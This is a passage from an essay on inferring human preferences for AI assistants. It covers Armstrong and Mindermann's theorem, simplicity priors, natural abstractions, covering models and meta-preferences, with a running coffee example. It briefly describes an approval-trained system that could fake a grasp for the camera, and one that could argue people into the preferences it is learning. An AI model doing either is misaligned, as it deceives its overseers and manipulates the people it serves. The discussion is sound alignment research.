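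Steiner's competent preferences are the ones that do well by this standard. Someone competently prefers two bananas to one if she takes two at breakfast, at midnight and after reading an argument against bananas. If her answer depends on the wording of the question or on which argument she heard first, the preference is not competent, even if she insists that she has it. Someone who has only ever had one banana at a time can still competently prefer two if that preference explains how she reacts to getting one. Competence also differs from importance, since people can be inconsistent about things they care about deeply and consistent about trivial things.

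### When the physiological model takes the lead

Suppose a goal-directed model of Maya is right about 90 per cent of her yes/no choices and takes 20 bits to describe. A physiological model is right about 99 per cent and takes 500 bits. If a model is right with probability q, and its stated confidence matches, it saves this many bits per choice:

1 + q log₂ q + (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

That is 0.531 for the goal-directed model and 0.919 for the physiological one. Their scores depend on how many choices the observer has seen:

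| Choices observed | Goal-directed model | Physiological model |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33 | −408 |
| 1,000 | 511 | 419 |
| 1,240 | 638 | 640 |
| 2,000 | 1,042 | 1,338 |

The physiological model starts 480 bits behind and gains 0.388 bits per choice, so it has the higher score after about 1,240 choices, or about four months at ten choices a day. An assistant that always relied on the highest-scoring model would then switch from bringing Maya tea to bringing her caffeine tablets, even though nothing about her had changed.

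Which model leads depends on the kinds of choices recorded as well as their number. The physiological model's 99 per cent accuracy may depend mainly on choices Maya makes when she is ill, exhausted or short of caffeine. If the record covers only ordinary days, and the model is right 91 per cent of the time on those, it needs about 14,800 choices to take the lead. An assistant that has already learned human physiology from textbooks, however, needs extra bits only for what is specific to Maya. If that takes 100 bits, and the model is right 99 per cent of the time, it takes the lead after 206 choices.

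A prediction method should behave this way, since more evidence should justify a more complicated model. But it is a problem if an assistant infers Maya's wants from whichever model scores best, because how long someone has watched her is a poor reason to change the account of what she wants. Steiner did note that the score needs a timescale, and he offered competence as a step towards a better definition.

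### Models with room for a preference

With enough data, the highest-scoring model could be a simulation of Maya's nerves and muscles, with no part that functions as a preference. An assistant couldn't use that model to rank its plans. Steiner therefore considers only *agent-shaped* models, which contain something like goals and something that turns them into actions.

He also wants the modelled agent to have human limitations. Maya could physically type out the formula for a drug that cures cancer, since it is only a string of characters. A model that counted this among her options would infer from her failure to type it that she doesn't want a cure.

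The agent shape matters most when a model without it predicts better. Suppose developers ask people to press a "like" button when they approve of what a system has done, then train the system to do whatever leads to a press. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early case like this, where a simulated robot hand had to grasp a ball. People judged the hand from a video, and sometimes they approved because they thought it had grasped the ball when it was only in front of it.

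A model on which people press "like" whenever the hand appears to hold the ball would predict those presses very well. A model on which they want the hand to hold the ball has to count some presses as mistakes, so it either predicts less accurately or needs extra bits to describe what people can see from the camera's position. But it can distinguish a ball the hand has grasped from one that only looks grasped. A system using the more predictive model would have no reason to prefer a real grasp to a picture of one held up to the camera. For Steiner, a model of someone's values therefore need not be the best available predictor of when they press "like".

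So a rule about the model's form does something that the score cannot. Researchers have tried to measure how well that form suits a given system. *Agents and Devices* (2018) compares two explanations of the same record of behaviour. One treats the system as an agent and looks for the goal that best explains its actions, allowing for occasional random ones. The other treats it as a device and looks for the best rule linking inputs to outputs, with the same allowance. The method picks the explanation that makes the record more probable. According to *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024), it was tested only on small grid worlds. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) instead treats goal-directedness as a matter of degree. A system is goal-directed towards some end to the extent that supposing it pursues that end helps to predict the system.

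These methods help to decide whether to treat something as an agent, but they help less in deciding which of several overlapping goals it has, as Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) point out in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. A mouse in a maze heads for some cheese. Its goal could be that piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and it may or may not care whether it eats now or later. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that, without precise definitions of the goals, it is generally very hard to tell a goal that meets certain conditions from one that meets those conditions plus one more. They conclude that measures of goal-directedness record how well a formal model fits a system and can't be considered objective.

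Experiments can answer some of their questions. An experimenter who swaps the cheese for bread will learn something about whether the mouse wants cheese in particular. But each swap settles only one condition, and there are endlessly many possible conditions. Maya's assistant has the same problem in working out whether Maya wants coffee, caffeine or alertness.

### Any reward function fits any behaviour

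Behaviour alone cannot reveal both a person's rewards and her planner, as Armstrong and Mindermann proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017; conference version 2018). A single choice is enough to show how the proof works.

Suppose the assistant offers Maya coffee or tea, and she always takes the coffee. Ignoring ties, she values one drink more than the other. A planner has to turn that ranking into a choice, and only four planners can do so. They pick the drink she values more, the drink she values less, always coffee, or always tea. Four combinations of planner and ranking lead to coffee:

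| Planner | Maya's ranking |
|---|---|
| Picks the drink she values more | Coffee above tea |
| Picks the drink she values less | Tea above coffee |
| Always picks coffee | Coffee above tea |
| Always picks coffee | Tea above coffee |

In two of the four she prefers tea, and another thousand coffees would not eliminate either.

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem covers any number of situations and actions. A *policy* lists what a person would do in every possible situation. For every policy and every reward function, there is a planner that produces that policy from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because we can choose a planner that ignores the reward function and outputs the policy. They also proved that if a planner can produce the policy at all, some reward function will make it do so.

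The theorem assumes that the observer already knows the whole policy. Some other ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning go away if the observer watches a rational person in enough different environments, but this one does not.

An assistant that acts on the wrong reward function can do a lot of damage. If rewards run from −1 to 1, bringing coffee could leave Maya 2 worse off than bringing tea, because her behaviour is compatible with valuing coffee at −1 and tea at 1. Bringing tea could be just as bad. Tossing a coin to choose the drink limits the average loss to 1. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that no assistant can guarantee better in general, because whatever it does, some reward function makes its loss at least half of the worst possible one.

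### Why the shortest explanation doesn't help

Nobody would take seriously the idea that Maya prefers tea but always picks coffee regardless. It seems contrived, and Occam's razor, the rule of preferring simpler explanations, ought to get rid of it. Armstrong and Mindermann tested this with Kolmogorov complexity, which measures how simple something is by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. They found three degenerate pairs of planner and reward function that are among the simplest possible:

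| Planner | Reward for coffee | Reward for tea | What an assistant serving this reward would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores rewards and picks coffee | 0 | 0 | Anything at all |
| Picks the higher reward | 1 | 0 | Bring coffee |
| Picks the lower reward | −1 | 0 | Bring tea |

A planner that picks the higher reward seems reasonable when there is only one choice to explain. It seems less reasonable when we apply the same method to Maya's whole life, giving a reward of 1 to whatever she does in each situation and 0 to everything else. This model implies that she has never made a mistake, and that even when she locked herself out of her flat, she wanted to.

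All three pairs are short for the same reason. In any pair that fits Maya, applying the planner to the reward function gives her policy, so no such pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy itself. Adding a few lines of code to that program produces any of the degenerate pairs. Suppose the program takes a million bits and the extra lines take 100. A sensible pair has to reproduce the policy and also record which of Maya's habits are mistakes. If that record takes another 50,000 bits, a learner that halves a hypothesis's probability for every extra bit will effectively rule out the sensible pair.

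Reversing both parts of any pair also leaves its predictions unchanged. If Maya wants to meet her deadlines and is fairly good at planning, putting a minus sign in front of both parts gives us a woman who wants to miss her deadlines but plans so badly that she usually meets them. The two minus signs add almost nothing to the length of the description. In some languages the two versions may even be equally short, since "pick the lowest" is as short as "pick the highest".

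Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that a sensible pair takes many more bits. Their evidence is that judgements about what counts as a mistake are detailed and vary a lot. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible pair would have to specify the size of such effects for every bias. Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and people sometimes change their minds about which choice is rational after hearing an argument. Each judgement therefore seems to add information that the behaviour doesn't contain.

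One critic objected that the same reasoning would make simplicity useless for finding laws of nature, a conclusion few people draw. A physicist could explain the history of the universe with an empty starting state and a law that lists everything that happens, and that pair would also be nearly as short as the shortest one. The critic also pointed out that the degenerate pairs are built from the policy. If the shortest way to generate Maya's behaviour uses her actual goals and way of pursuing them, the sensible pair would be the shortest and the degenerate ones slightly longer.

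That is a good reply to the conjecture, because showing that human values are complicated doesn't show that something simpler generates the behaviour. It is less effective against the reversed pairs, which are close in length to the originals. The critic also doubted that the shortest account of a brain would divide neatly into a planner and a reward function. The account might have dozens of parts, and someone would have to decide which parts the assistant should serve and which it should correct.

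Length also depends on the programming language. We could design one in which the sensible pair is the single symbol 0 and every alternative is extremely long. For any two languages, the lengths differ by at most a fixed number of bits, but that number can be as large as we like, depending on the languages. Armstrong and Mindermann limit their result to "reasonable" languages, in which short programs can do simple things such as finding a maximum or changing a sign. This restriction is fair, but someone still has to choose a language before using simplicity to choose a model. The 20 and 500 bits in Maya's example would also change if the language had a short word for "caffeine" and none for "deadline".

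Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Penalising slow programs doesn't help, because a planner that ignores rewards runs as fast as the policy does. Limiting the length of only the planner or only the reward function doesn't help either, because one half of each degenerate pair is trivial. Rohin Shah, introducing Armstrong's earlier account of the result, cautioned that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity. He thought it suggested, but did not prove, that the penalties machine learning developers place on complicated models would fail too.

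*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) proposes a different standard, resource rationality, which assumes that people make good use of limited time, memory and attention. This assumption allows for forgetting a password but not for reliably choosing the worst option. Armstrong and Mindermann had already considered the idea, but they thought it extremely hard to apply and objected that it treats human goals as roughly the same as evolution's. Even knowing the correct planner may not be enough. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) proves that observing someone who discounts hyperbolically, like Alice on her way to lunch, does not tell a learner enough to identify the best way to act on her behalf.

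### The reply from chess

Many people's first reaction to these theorems is that good play obviously reveals what a player wants. A commenter on Armstrong's post *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* imagined a tournament of 100 chess programs with different preferences. Some would rather lose with both bishops than win without them, while others would give up the game to capture a rook. The commenter thought that a strong program would benefit from working out its opponent's preferences from the early moves, and that by the final moves anyone could work them out.

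This reply rules out the reversed models. Suppose we say that a grandmaster wants to lose and always picks the move that serves this aim worst. To find that move, she has to do the same calculation as a player who wants to win. The two descriptions differ only in whether "wants" refers to the outcome her calculation steers towards or to its opposite, and people ordinarily use the word for the outcome it steers towards. We can build this usage into a learner by requiring a planner to do much better than chance at getting whatever its reward function rewards. Armstrong and Mindermann would call that requirement a *normative assumption*, because it concerns what counts as a want or a mistake and can't be learned from observation, but hardly anyone would reject it.

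Armstrong answered by asking about a chess program that holds on to its bishops even when this makes it lose. Its goal may be to keep them, or its goal may be to win and its programmer set the value of a bishop too high. Both models describe a player that does far better than chance, so the requirement doesn't rule out either one.

The commenter then suggested a weaker assumption, that people learn from experience. Suppose a toddler sees a cupcake and a cricket, eats the cricket and cries, but by the fiftieth occasion reliably takes the cupcake and smiles. If we assume that choices improve with practice, this change is good evidence that the toddler prefers cupcakes, and the smiles become evidence too. The assumption would help with the bishops if the program could learn from its defeats. However, Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that this general kind of learning reveals only a person's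 favourite option in each situation, which isn't enough when the café is shut.

Armstrong had a similar argument with another reader, who described going into the kitchen, picking up a knife and making a sandwich instead of stabbing himself. That one observation, together with common sense, rules out the reversed model. The reader thought a few obvious constraints like this might be enough. Armstrong agreed that each one removes many candidates, but expected so many to remain that adding enough constraints would amount to writing the right reward function by hand.

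Shah and colleagues' simulations give the reader some support, since their learner did far better at inferring the planner and the rewards together when its planner started out close to rational. This shows that a modest assumption can help a lot, but each simulated person had only one bias and acted on a small grid, so the same assumption might not be enough for Maya.

### The argument that no level is privileged

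Steiner's claim that no level of description contains a person's true values can be set out in four premises:

1. Observers attribute preferences to a person by means of models.
2. Several models, at different levels, predict her well.
3. In some situations, those models attribute conflicting preferences to her.
4. Nothing independent of human judgement ranks the models.

If all four are true, then when the models conflict, nothing independent of human judgement makes one of them right about what she wants.

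The premises that several models predict well and that they conflict are well supported. Loomes and Pogrebna's participants each had stable prices for the bets and stable choices between them, but their prices implied different preferences from their choices.

The premise about attribution is less clear, because it has a weak reading and a strong one. On the weak reading, we learn about preferences only through models. The same is true of electrons, and it gives us no reason to doubt that there are facts about them. On the strong reading, a preference exists only as part of a model, just as a constellation exists only as part of a way of dividing up the sky. Several commenters on Armstrong's post took this view, regarding values as a simplification that people use when the real mechanism is too complex to deal with directly.

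The strong reading isn't true of everything. Many chess programs store a formula for evaluating positions and search for moves that raise the result, so it is a fact about the program that it pursues high values of that formula. If neuroscientists found one such formula in the brain, the argument would fail. But Robinson and Berridge found at least two systems, one for "wanting" and one for "liking", and one can change without the other.

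The argument therefore depends mostly on the claim that nothing ranks the models. The competence score doesn't provide an independent ranking, because it depends on how long the observer watches and what language they write in, and simplicity doesn't provide one either. But the failure of two methods doesn't show that every method will fail. A reader of Steiner's series objected that his reasons show only how hard it is to find or define a good account of someone's values, and that a good account might still exist.

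Commenters on Armstrong's post made the same point with everyday examples. Nobody can say exactly how few hairs make a person bald, yet we know that many people are bald. Someone who goes to the shop for milk knows why she went, even though a theorist could build a model on which she hates milk and bought it for other reasons.

Steiner replied to his reader that he was mainly arguing against the assumption that people have a utility function with which we can compare an AI system's results. He wanted a way to say that a system has gone wrong without relying on such a standard. This objection is narrower and easier to defend than the conclusion of the four premises.

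Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem blocks one form of the objection, that the ambiguity comes from a shortage of behavioural evidence, because the ambiguity remains even when the observer knows everything the person would ever do. But facts about how she decides might still settle what she wants, as a poker example from the same paper shows. Alice has a full house, which Bob can beat only if he holds the two remaining tens, and he has been playing very confidently. She calls his bet, perhaps to win his money or perhaps to charm him by letting him win.

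Armstrong and Mindermann wrote a short program for each possibility. In one, Alice estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half. In the other, she estimates it from Bob's manner and calls if it is below a half. The two programs make the same move, but someone who read the code would know which Alice wanted the money.

To read the code that way, though, an observer has to trust that the variable called "chance of winning" represents Alice's chance of winning. Neurons have no such labels. Dennett's intentional stance doesn't solve this problem, because its purpose is to predict, and two interpretations of the same neurons can predict equally well but differ about what the person wants. In *Preferences as an instinctive stance*, Armstrong distinguishes it from a *preference stance*, which people take to find out what someone wants so that they can help her get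 it.

The argument is therefore strongest for choices that people themselves find hard to classify. Behaviour, knowledge of the brain and the ordinary meaning of "want" all support the same conclusion about the trip to buy milk. When a worker plans to have an apple but takes a Mars bar, "want" in its ordinary meaning could apply to either, and there may be nothing further to discover. This vagueness does not justify an assistant in choosing any model it likes, since many models are clearly wrong about both the shopper and the worker.

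### Whether the world picks the level

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, has proposed something that could rank descriptions without human judgement. He describes one source of the problem in an interview, AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022). Biologists say that the bacterium E. coli gathers information about its surroundings and makes decisions. But their working models of it are simple systems of equations with a few feedback loops, and they have no method for deriving its goals from those equations.

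Wentworth proposes the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis. *Natural Abstractions*, a review of the research, divides it into two claims. The first is that complicated systems have small, high-level summaries, as temperature summarises the motion of a gas's molecules. The second is that many different kinds of mind learn the same summaries. Language offers some support for this. People can learn what someone means by "snow" from a few examples, which would be impossible if every way of grouping atoms were a serious candidate for the word's meaning. If what a person wants were a natural abstraction, people and AI systems would arrive at the same concept of it, and the structure of the world would determine the level at which to describe it.

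Steiner replied in *Take 4*, a short post from December 2022, that there may be too many natural abstractions. People talk about one another in several vocabularies, and more than one of them contains something we call "human values". If one of these concepts is natural, the others probably are too, and they may even blend into one another. The structure of the world would then mostly determine what we mean, and people would have to settle the rest by choosing examples carefully and setting high standards for the results.

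A published answer, *Contra Steiner on Too Many Natural Abstractions*, argues that abstractions can be more or less natural. A concept is more natural the more strongly efficient learners favour it and the easier it is to locate in a good model of the world. On this view, the most natural concept of human values would be a minimal one that captures what the various models have in common. The post describes its position as unconfident. When a commenter asked what anyone could use the minimal model for, the reply was that it would be a safe target for a powerful AI system, with no supporting argument.

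All three of our models of Maya allow the assistant to fetch a coffee when the café is open, so their common core would include that. When the café is shut, their recommendations differ, and a model made only of what they share would recommend nothing. Such a model might keep an assistant away from plans that all three models rule out, which is valuable, but we can't use it to choose between levels.

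Some also doubt that different minds converge on the same abstractions. *Abstractions are not Natural* notes that a system whose sensors can't detect colour will never form the concept of blue, however well it learns. It also suggests that, for any abstraction, some set of senses would prevent a learner from forming it. Conversely, an assistant that can read hormone levels might divide up Maya's motives in ways that she doesn't. In *Results don’t discuss encoding/representation of abstractions*, Wentworth agrees with another criticism, that his theorems concern infinite limits while real abstractions involve finite systems. Even if the hypothesis is right about gases and snow, there may be several good ways to describe what someone wants.

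### A model broad enough to contain the true one

Lang and Forré take a different approach. They leave the exact model of the person open and ask for one broad enough to include the truth as a special case. In their framework, a person cares about certain features of an outcome, and the value of the outcome to her is a sum:

value = strength of feature 1 × how much she likes it + strength of feature 2 × how much she likes it + …

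A person bases her feedback on the strengths she believes the features have. The people who approved of the robot hand liked grasping and believed they were seeing it. A system with an accurate model of their beliefs can attribute their approval to grasping, which solves the problem of the "like" button.

In one of Lang and Forré's examples, a child rates four stories:

| Story | Rule-breaking | Non-linear storytelling | Scariness | Moral lessons | Rating |
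|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Her ratings of stories B and D are consistent only if she values non-linear storytelling at 2 and moral lessons at −1. Her rating of story A then implies a value of −2 for rule-breaking, and her rating of story C implies a value of 1 for scariness. If these are the only features she cares about, four ratings are enough to predict her opinion of any story.

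Feedback can also leave gaps. Suppose only one piece of code has a security flaw, and the reviewer doesn't notice the flaw. The ratings then contain no information about how the reviewer feels about security flaws, and a learner could conclude that flaws are good. Adding a piece of code in which the reviewer notices a flaw closes the gap. The learner can still use the rating of the code that the reviewer misread, as long as it knows what the reviewer believed.

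Since nobody knows a person's exact list of features, Lang and Forré introduce *covering*. A broad model covers a narrow one if, for every set of likes the narrow model allows, the broad one allows a set that gives every outcome the same value and leads to the same feedback. Lang and Forré prove a result for models that cover the true one, provided feedback is enough to determine the value of every outcome within the model. Any set of likes in such a model that matches the feedback gives every outcome its true value, so the learner doesn't need to know which narrower model is true.

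For example, suppose Maya rates a coffee at 5 and a decaf at 2. A model based only on flavour would give both drinks the same rating, and one based only on caffeine would give the decaf 0. A model with both features includes these two models as special cases, and it fits the ratings if flavour is worth 2 and caffeine is worth 3. It also predicts that a caffeine tablet would be worth 3 to her. The assistant has used features from two levels of description without deciding in advance which level is right.

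Lang and Forré proved that a covering model always leaves at least as much ambiguity as the true one, so it may need more feedback. For example, before Maya rated the decaf, any split of the 5 points between flavour and caffeine would have fitted. Background knowledge can reduce this ambiguity. If children who like scary stories always dislike moral lessons to the same degree, the child's ratings of stories A, B and D are enough.

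For practical use, Lang and Forré suggest taking the features from foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. Interpretability researchers have found that simple linear calculations can convert these models' internal activity into concepts that people recognise. If such a calculation could also recover the features a person cares about, and what she believes about them, the foundation model's features would cover hers. Lang and Forré leave testing this proposal to future experiments.

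Covering makes it less necessary to know the right model, but Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies. Lang and Forré assume that people rate outcomes higher when they believe the outcomes contain more of what they like. A class that also included people who rate everything in reverse would cover more possibilities, but then no amount of feedback would be enough to distinguish an outcome Maya loves from one she hates.

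The framework also assumes that each outcome has one true value. If Maya gives the same three o'clock coffee a 5 in the afternoon and a −1 when she is lying awake, no fixed set of likes matches both ratings. Adding the time of the rating as a feature would let the model match both, but the model would then contain two values for one cup of coffee, and someone would still have to tell the assistant which to act on.

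## Letting people decide how they are modelled

Maya could tell the assistant which rating of the coffee to act on. People often have opinions about how others should interpret them. A smoker may call his craving an addiction and ask his friends not to treat it as a wish. Someone who shouts "I never want to see you again" may ask people the next day not to hold her to it. These are *meta-preferences*, preferences about how others should infer, weigh or change one's own preferences.

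Steiner thinks meta-preferences should help determine which model an assistant uses. If no level of description contains Maya's true values, an assistant can't check its model against them, but it can try to model her as she wants to be modelled. Steiner's *Meta-Preferences Are Weird* gives smoking as a clear example. A model of a smoker's behaviour will predict that he buys cigarettes, but he may not want an assistant to treat that prediction as what he wants.

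This suggests using different models for different tasks. To plan, an assistant needs its most accurate model of the world, which may be a physiological one that predicts when Maya's headache will start and whether a coffee will keep her awake. To decide what would count as helping her, it can use a model she accepts. It could then benefit from the physiological model's better predictions without switching Maya from tea to caffeine tablets.

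The assistant would have to work in a loop. It starts with some model of Maya and uses it to interpret what she says and does about being modelled, such as calling the coffee a habit or hiding the pods. It then gives more weight to the models she seems to endorse, and uses those to interpret her again. Steiner has not formalised this as an algorithm. When a reader asked whether he had, he said an attempt would contain quantities that hide the hard problems, such as a measure of how agent-shaped a model is.

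### The level at which people describe their own acts

Asking people what they are doing might reveal the right level. In the 1980s, the psychologists Robin Vallacher and Daniel Wegner studied how people answer that question and called their account *action identification theory*. They ranked descriptions of an act much as Anscombe did. One description is higher than another if it makes sense to say that a person does the first by doing the second. People clean the house by washing the floors, so "cleaning the house" is higher than "washing the floors".

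*The Emergence of Action* (Wegner, Vallacher and colleagues, 1984) gives the theory three principles. People carry out an act under whichever description is uppermost in their minds. If a higher and a lower description are both available, they tend towards the higher one. But if they can't manage the act while thinking of it that way, they drop to a lower one. An inexperienced cook who sets out to make a meal may have to think about boiling water, or even about finding the kettle. Vallacher, Wegner and Somoza (1989) add that concern about performing well often moves people to a lower description too.

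In telephone interviews, people a month away from their wedding tended to describe getting married as expressing their love. People interviewed the day before described it as hiring a photographer, getting a special outfit and saying vows. A month after the wedding, people again gave high-level descriptions, but a popular one was now "getting problems".

Wegner and colleagues thought that people who are busy with details become open to a new account of what the details are for. They tested this on 61 students, who listed either what they did as part of going to college or what they did as a result of it. The students then read a fake newspaper article saying either that college improves people's sex lives or that it impairs them. On a scale of belief from 3 to 21, students who had listed details averaged 11.9 for the article claiming improvement and 11.4 for the one claiming impairment. Those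 who had listed results averaged 10.9 and 8.3.

In the next experiment, 40 students who drank coffee every day had a cup in the laboratory without being told it was decaffeinated. Some drank from an ordinary cup, and others from a cup fixed on top of a tin can full of rocks. In a separate check with 32 students, the awkward cup made them more likely to describe drinking coffee as swallowing or lifting a cup, and less likely to describe it as promoting their caffeine habit.

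The 40 students then filled in a loaded questionnaire, which suggested either that coffee makes people seek stimulation or that it makes them avoid it. Finally, they listened to music and set the volume on a scale from 1 to 7.

| What the questionnaire suggested | Ordinary cup | Awkward cup |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee makes people seek stimulation | 4.22 | 5.47 |
| Coffee makes people avoid stimulation | 5.20 | 4.03 |

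Students with the awkward cup followed the suggestion. Those with the ordinary cup did not. If anything, they did the opposite, though that difference was not statistically significant. The difference may still exaggerate the cup's effect. If both ordinary-cup groups had set the volume at their combined average of about 4.7, the awkward cup would have shifted the volume by about 0.7 points instead of 1.2. With about ten students in each group, the experiment is suggestive at best.

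The theory does not give a single answer for Maya, because her description of what she is doing changes with the situation. On a normal afternoon she might say that she is keeping herself going until six. If the coffee machine jams, she will say that she is trying to get the lid off. Once she has her coffee, she may accept someone else's account of why she wanted it. How she describes an act is also different from how she wants others to model her. While she struggles with the lid, she would not want an assistant to conclude that she values open lids. People's preference for higher-level descriptions is some evidence that they would usually choose a goal-directed model over a physiological one, but many different goals could explain why someone makes the same cup of coffee.

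### From partial preferences to a utility function

Stuart Armstrong has given the most detailed account of how a system could use meta-preferences. His 2019 research agenda describes how to combine one person's preferences at one time into a single utility function, which gives every possible outcome a number. He had already proved with Mindermann that behaviour alone cannot reveal what someone wants, so he starts with an assumption about where to find preferences. In the Future of Life Institute interview *Synthesizing a human’s preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), he says that what people do and what they say can both mislead, and that their mental models are a better place to find their preferences.

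The basic unit is a *partial preference*, which compares two situations that differ in one respect and ignores nearly everything else. Someone going to the cinema imagines seeing the film with a friend and seeing it alone, and prefers the first. Her mental picture contains the film, herself and the friend, and almost nothing else would change it. To use such a preference, a system has to work out what each part of the picture refers to. Armstrong proposes doing this by checking which things in the world a person's mental variables help to predict.

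People have only a few of these pictures in mind at any moment, so the system must also estimate how they would respond to questions nobody has asked. Armstrong limits these questions to *one-step hypotheticals*, which are short and stay close to the person's present state of mind, because a long series of questions could create the preferences it was meant to find. Even short questions can fail to reveal what someone will want. *Preference conditional on circumstances and past preference satisfaction* gives the case of someone who wants apples today and will want oranges tomorrow, but wrongly believes she will still want apples. Armstrong regards this as a strong practical reason to assess preferences over a period instead of at one moment.

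Each partial preference has a weight, which is how strongly the person holds it. The system groups similar preferences, extends them to situations the person has not considered, puts them on a common scale and adds them up. Suppose Maya's preference for coffee over tea at three o'clock has a weight of 6, and her preference for sleeping well has a weight of 4 in favour of tea, so the total favours coffee by 2.

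Meta-preferences then change the weights. If Maya wishes her cravings counted for less, strongly enough to halve the first weight, tea wins by 4 to 3. If a weaker wish cuts that weight by only a quarter, coffee still wins by 4.5 to 4. A higher-order preference therefore does not automatically overrule a lower one, whereas it would in a layered scheme where values always outrank wants.

Armstrong treats preferences about one's own identity differently because he thinks they are more fragile. Adding them up could sacrifice one completely, so he suggests a function that stays close to the lowest value. Suppose one plan scores 9 for being honest and 1 for being kind, and another scores 5 and 4. Addition favours the first plan by 10 to 9, but comparing the lowest scores favours the second by 4 to 1. These rules are defaults that guarantee the process reaches an answer, and a person with strong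 views about the process can override many of them.

The synthesis also removes preferences that rest on false beliefs. If a man wants to date someone because he thinks it would make him happy and respected, the system records that he wants happiness and respect, and steers him away from the relationship if he is deluded about it. This gives an answer to the question de Font-Reaulx left open. If Maya wrongly believes that coffee won't keep her awake, Armstrong's system would rely on her wish to sleep and the real effects of coffee.

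*Full toy model for preference learning* applies the procedure to a simple agent with contradictory preferences. After working through the example, Armstrong suspected there might be a cleaner way to combine those preferences. A commenter on the agenda, who values positive conscious experience but has no idea how to tell which physical systems have it, raised a more basic worry. Extending that preference to every possible outcome would require solving a hard problem in philosophy. Armstrong agreed that standard machine learning could not do this yet, but thought the difficulty was in working out what the person's concepts refer to.

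### Why end with a utility function?

Armstrong wants to model people's preferences with a utility function because he expects it to be stable, though he does not claim that people have one. Preferences that contradict each other may drift as people gain more control over their own minds, and he thinks that people without a consistent utility function tend to lose things they value for no gain. A utility function is also easy to move from one system or situation to another.

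The argument from loss is weaker than it looks, because nobody can exploit the pizza eater described earlier, even though she has no utility function over toppings. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues more generally that rationality does not require global coherence, and that developers could build tool-like systems whose preferences are coherent only locally. Stability also has a drawback for people who expect to change their minds. Armstrong acknowledges that many people see moral growth as part of who they are, but he had no satisfactory way to preserve it.

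Armstrong rejected a tidier option, *reflective equilibrium*, in which people revise their preferences and meta-preferences until the two agree. He points out that someone who doesn't care about anything has already reached it, so pushing preferences towards agreement also pushes them towards simplicity. He would rather leave preferences messy than lose something valuable.

In the reply *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, Steiner is sympathetic but doubts that people should be relied on for methods of reasoning about their preferences, because they often say things about this that would be disastrous if a machine acted on them. Armstrong's procedure collects many separate answers and relies on the person's own principles to combine them, with no explicit model of the person to keep the results consistent. Steiner would put more effort into learning to model people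 in the terms they use themselves.

A commenter objected that the terms should not matter much. He wants his body to stay healthy, so his values already concern biology, and a system with detailed knowledge of biology could express them at that level. Steiner answered that "healthy" is more abstract than a list of what each organ should do. With present medicine, both descriptions lead to the same treatment. With better technology, someone who wants to be healthy might be happy to become a cyborg, while someone who wants to preserve her organs would refuse.

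Steiner later advised researchers to avoid talking about "the human's utility function" wherever they can, because someone who takes it as the target will design systems to find something that doesn't exist. He recommends aiming for a process that people can trust, and asking how they can tell the system what they want and how they could come to trust what it does with the answer. Armstrong also says that his function is constructed, not discovered, and Steiner credits Armstrong with many of the ideas in his own account. They disagree about whether the process should end with a function for the machine to maximise. An advantage of Armstrong's version is that critics can find the step they disagree with. Steiner's leaves it less clear what would make a process trustworthy, other than people's approval.

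### The starting model

The assistant has to infer Maya's meta-preferences before it can act on them, and to do that it already needs a model of her. If it treats her midnight complaint as a considered judgement, it will infer that she wants it to discount her afternoon orders, but it will infer the opposite if it attributes the complaint to tiredness.

We can see how much the starting point matters by putting numbers on the loop. Suppose the assistant gives a weight w to the model built from Maya's afternoons and 1 − w to the one built from her nights. On each model's reading, 80 per cent of what Maya says about herself endorses that model and 20 per cent endorses the other. After each round, the assistant multiplies each weight by the endorsement the model receives from the current mixture, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1:

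new weight of the afternoon model ∝ w × (0.8w + 0.2(1 − w))

If the assistant starts with 60 per cent confidence in the afternoon model, it reaches 66 per cent after one round and 97 per cent after five. If it starts with 40 per cent, it falls to 3 per cent after five rounds. Maya has said and done the same things in both cases, so the final 97 per cent comes from a small initial lean that the loop has amplified.

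Steiner admits in *Goodhart*, the last post in his series, that the standard refers to itself, but he thinks this is acceptable because any learner has to start from some assumption. Even learning from humans rather than from the evolutionary process that produced them is a choice that no amount of data about humans could settle. This is a fair answer to anyone who wants a method without assumptions, but it does not justify confidence in a result that a slightly different assumption would have reversed.

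The circle does much less harm when the models agree about the person's meta-preferences. If Maya said both in the afternoon and at night that nobody should count what she says when she is angry, an assistant could start from either model and reach the same rule. Developers could test for this by running the loop from several starting models and acting only on the meta-preferences that all the runs share, though this test would leave the coffee question undecided.

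Meta-preferences can also conflict with each other. Someone may want a simple moral system and want to keep all the subtle things she cares about. The wish for simplicity is simple, so a rule that favoured simple preferences would reinforce it every time the system applied the rule. Armstrong prevents such loops by ordering meta-preferences so that each can change the weights only of those below it, and by using the default method at the top. However, the designer chooses the order and the default. Preferences that refer to themselves, such as a wish to penalise all simple meta-preferences, remain an open problem in his scheme.

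### Talking someone into a model

Many meta-preferences depend on what happens to a person. In *Conditional meta preferences*, Armstrong gives examples such as wanting to accept a philosophical position if someone presents a very convincing argument for it, or wanting to drop a belief if most of one's friends turn against it. These attitudes are reasonable, but a system that can produce arguments or influence someone's friends could use them to change the preferences it is supposed to be learning.

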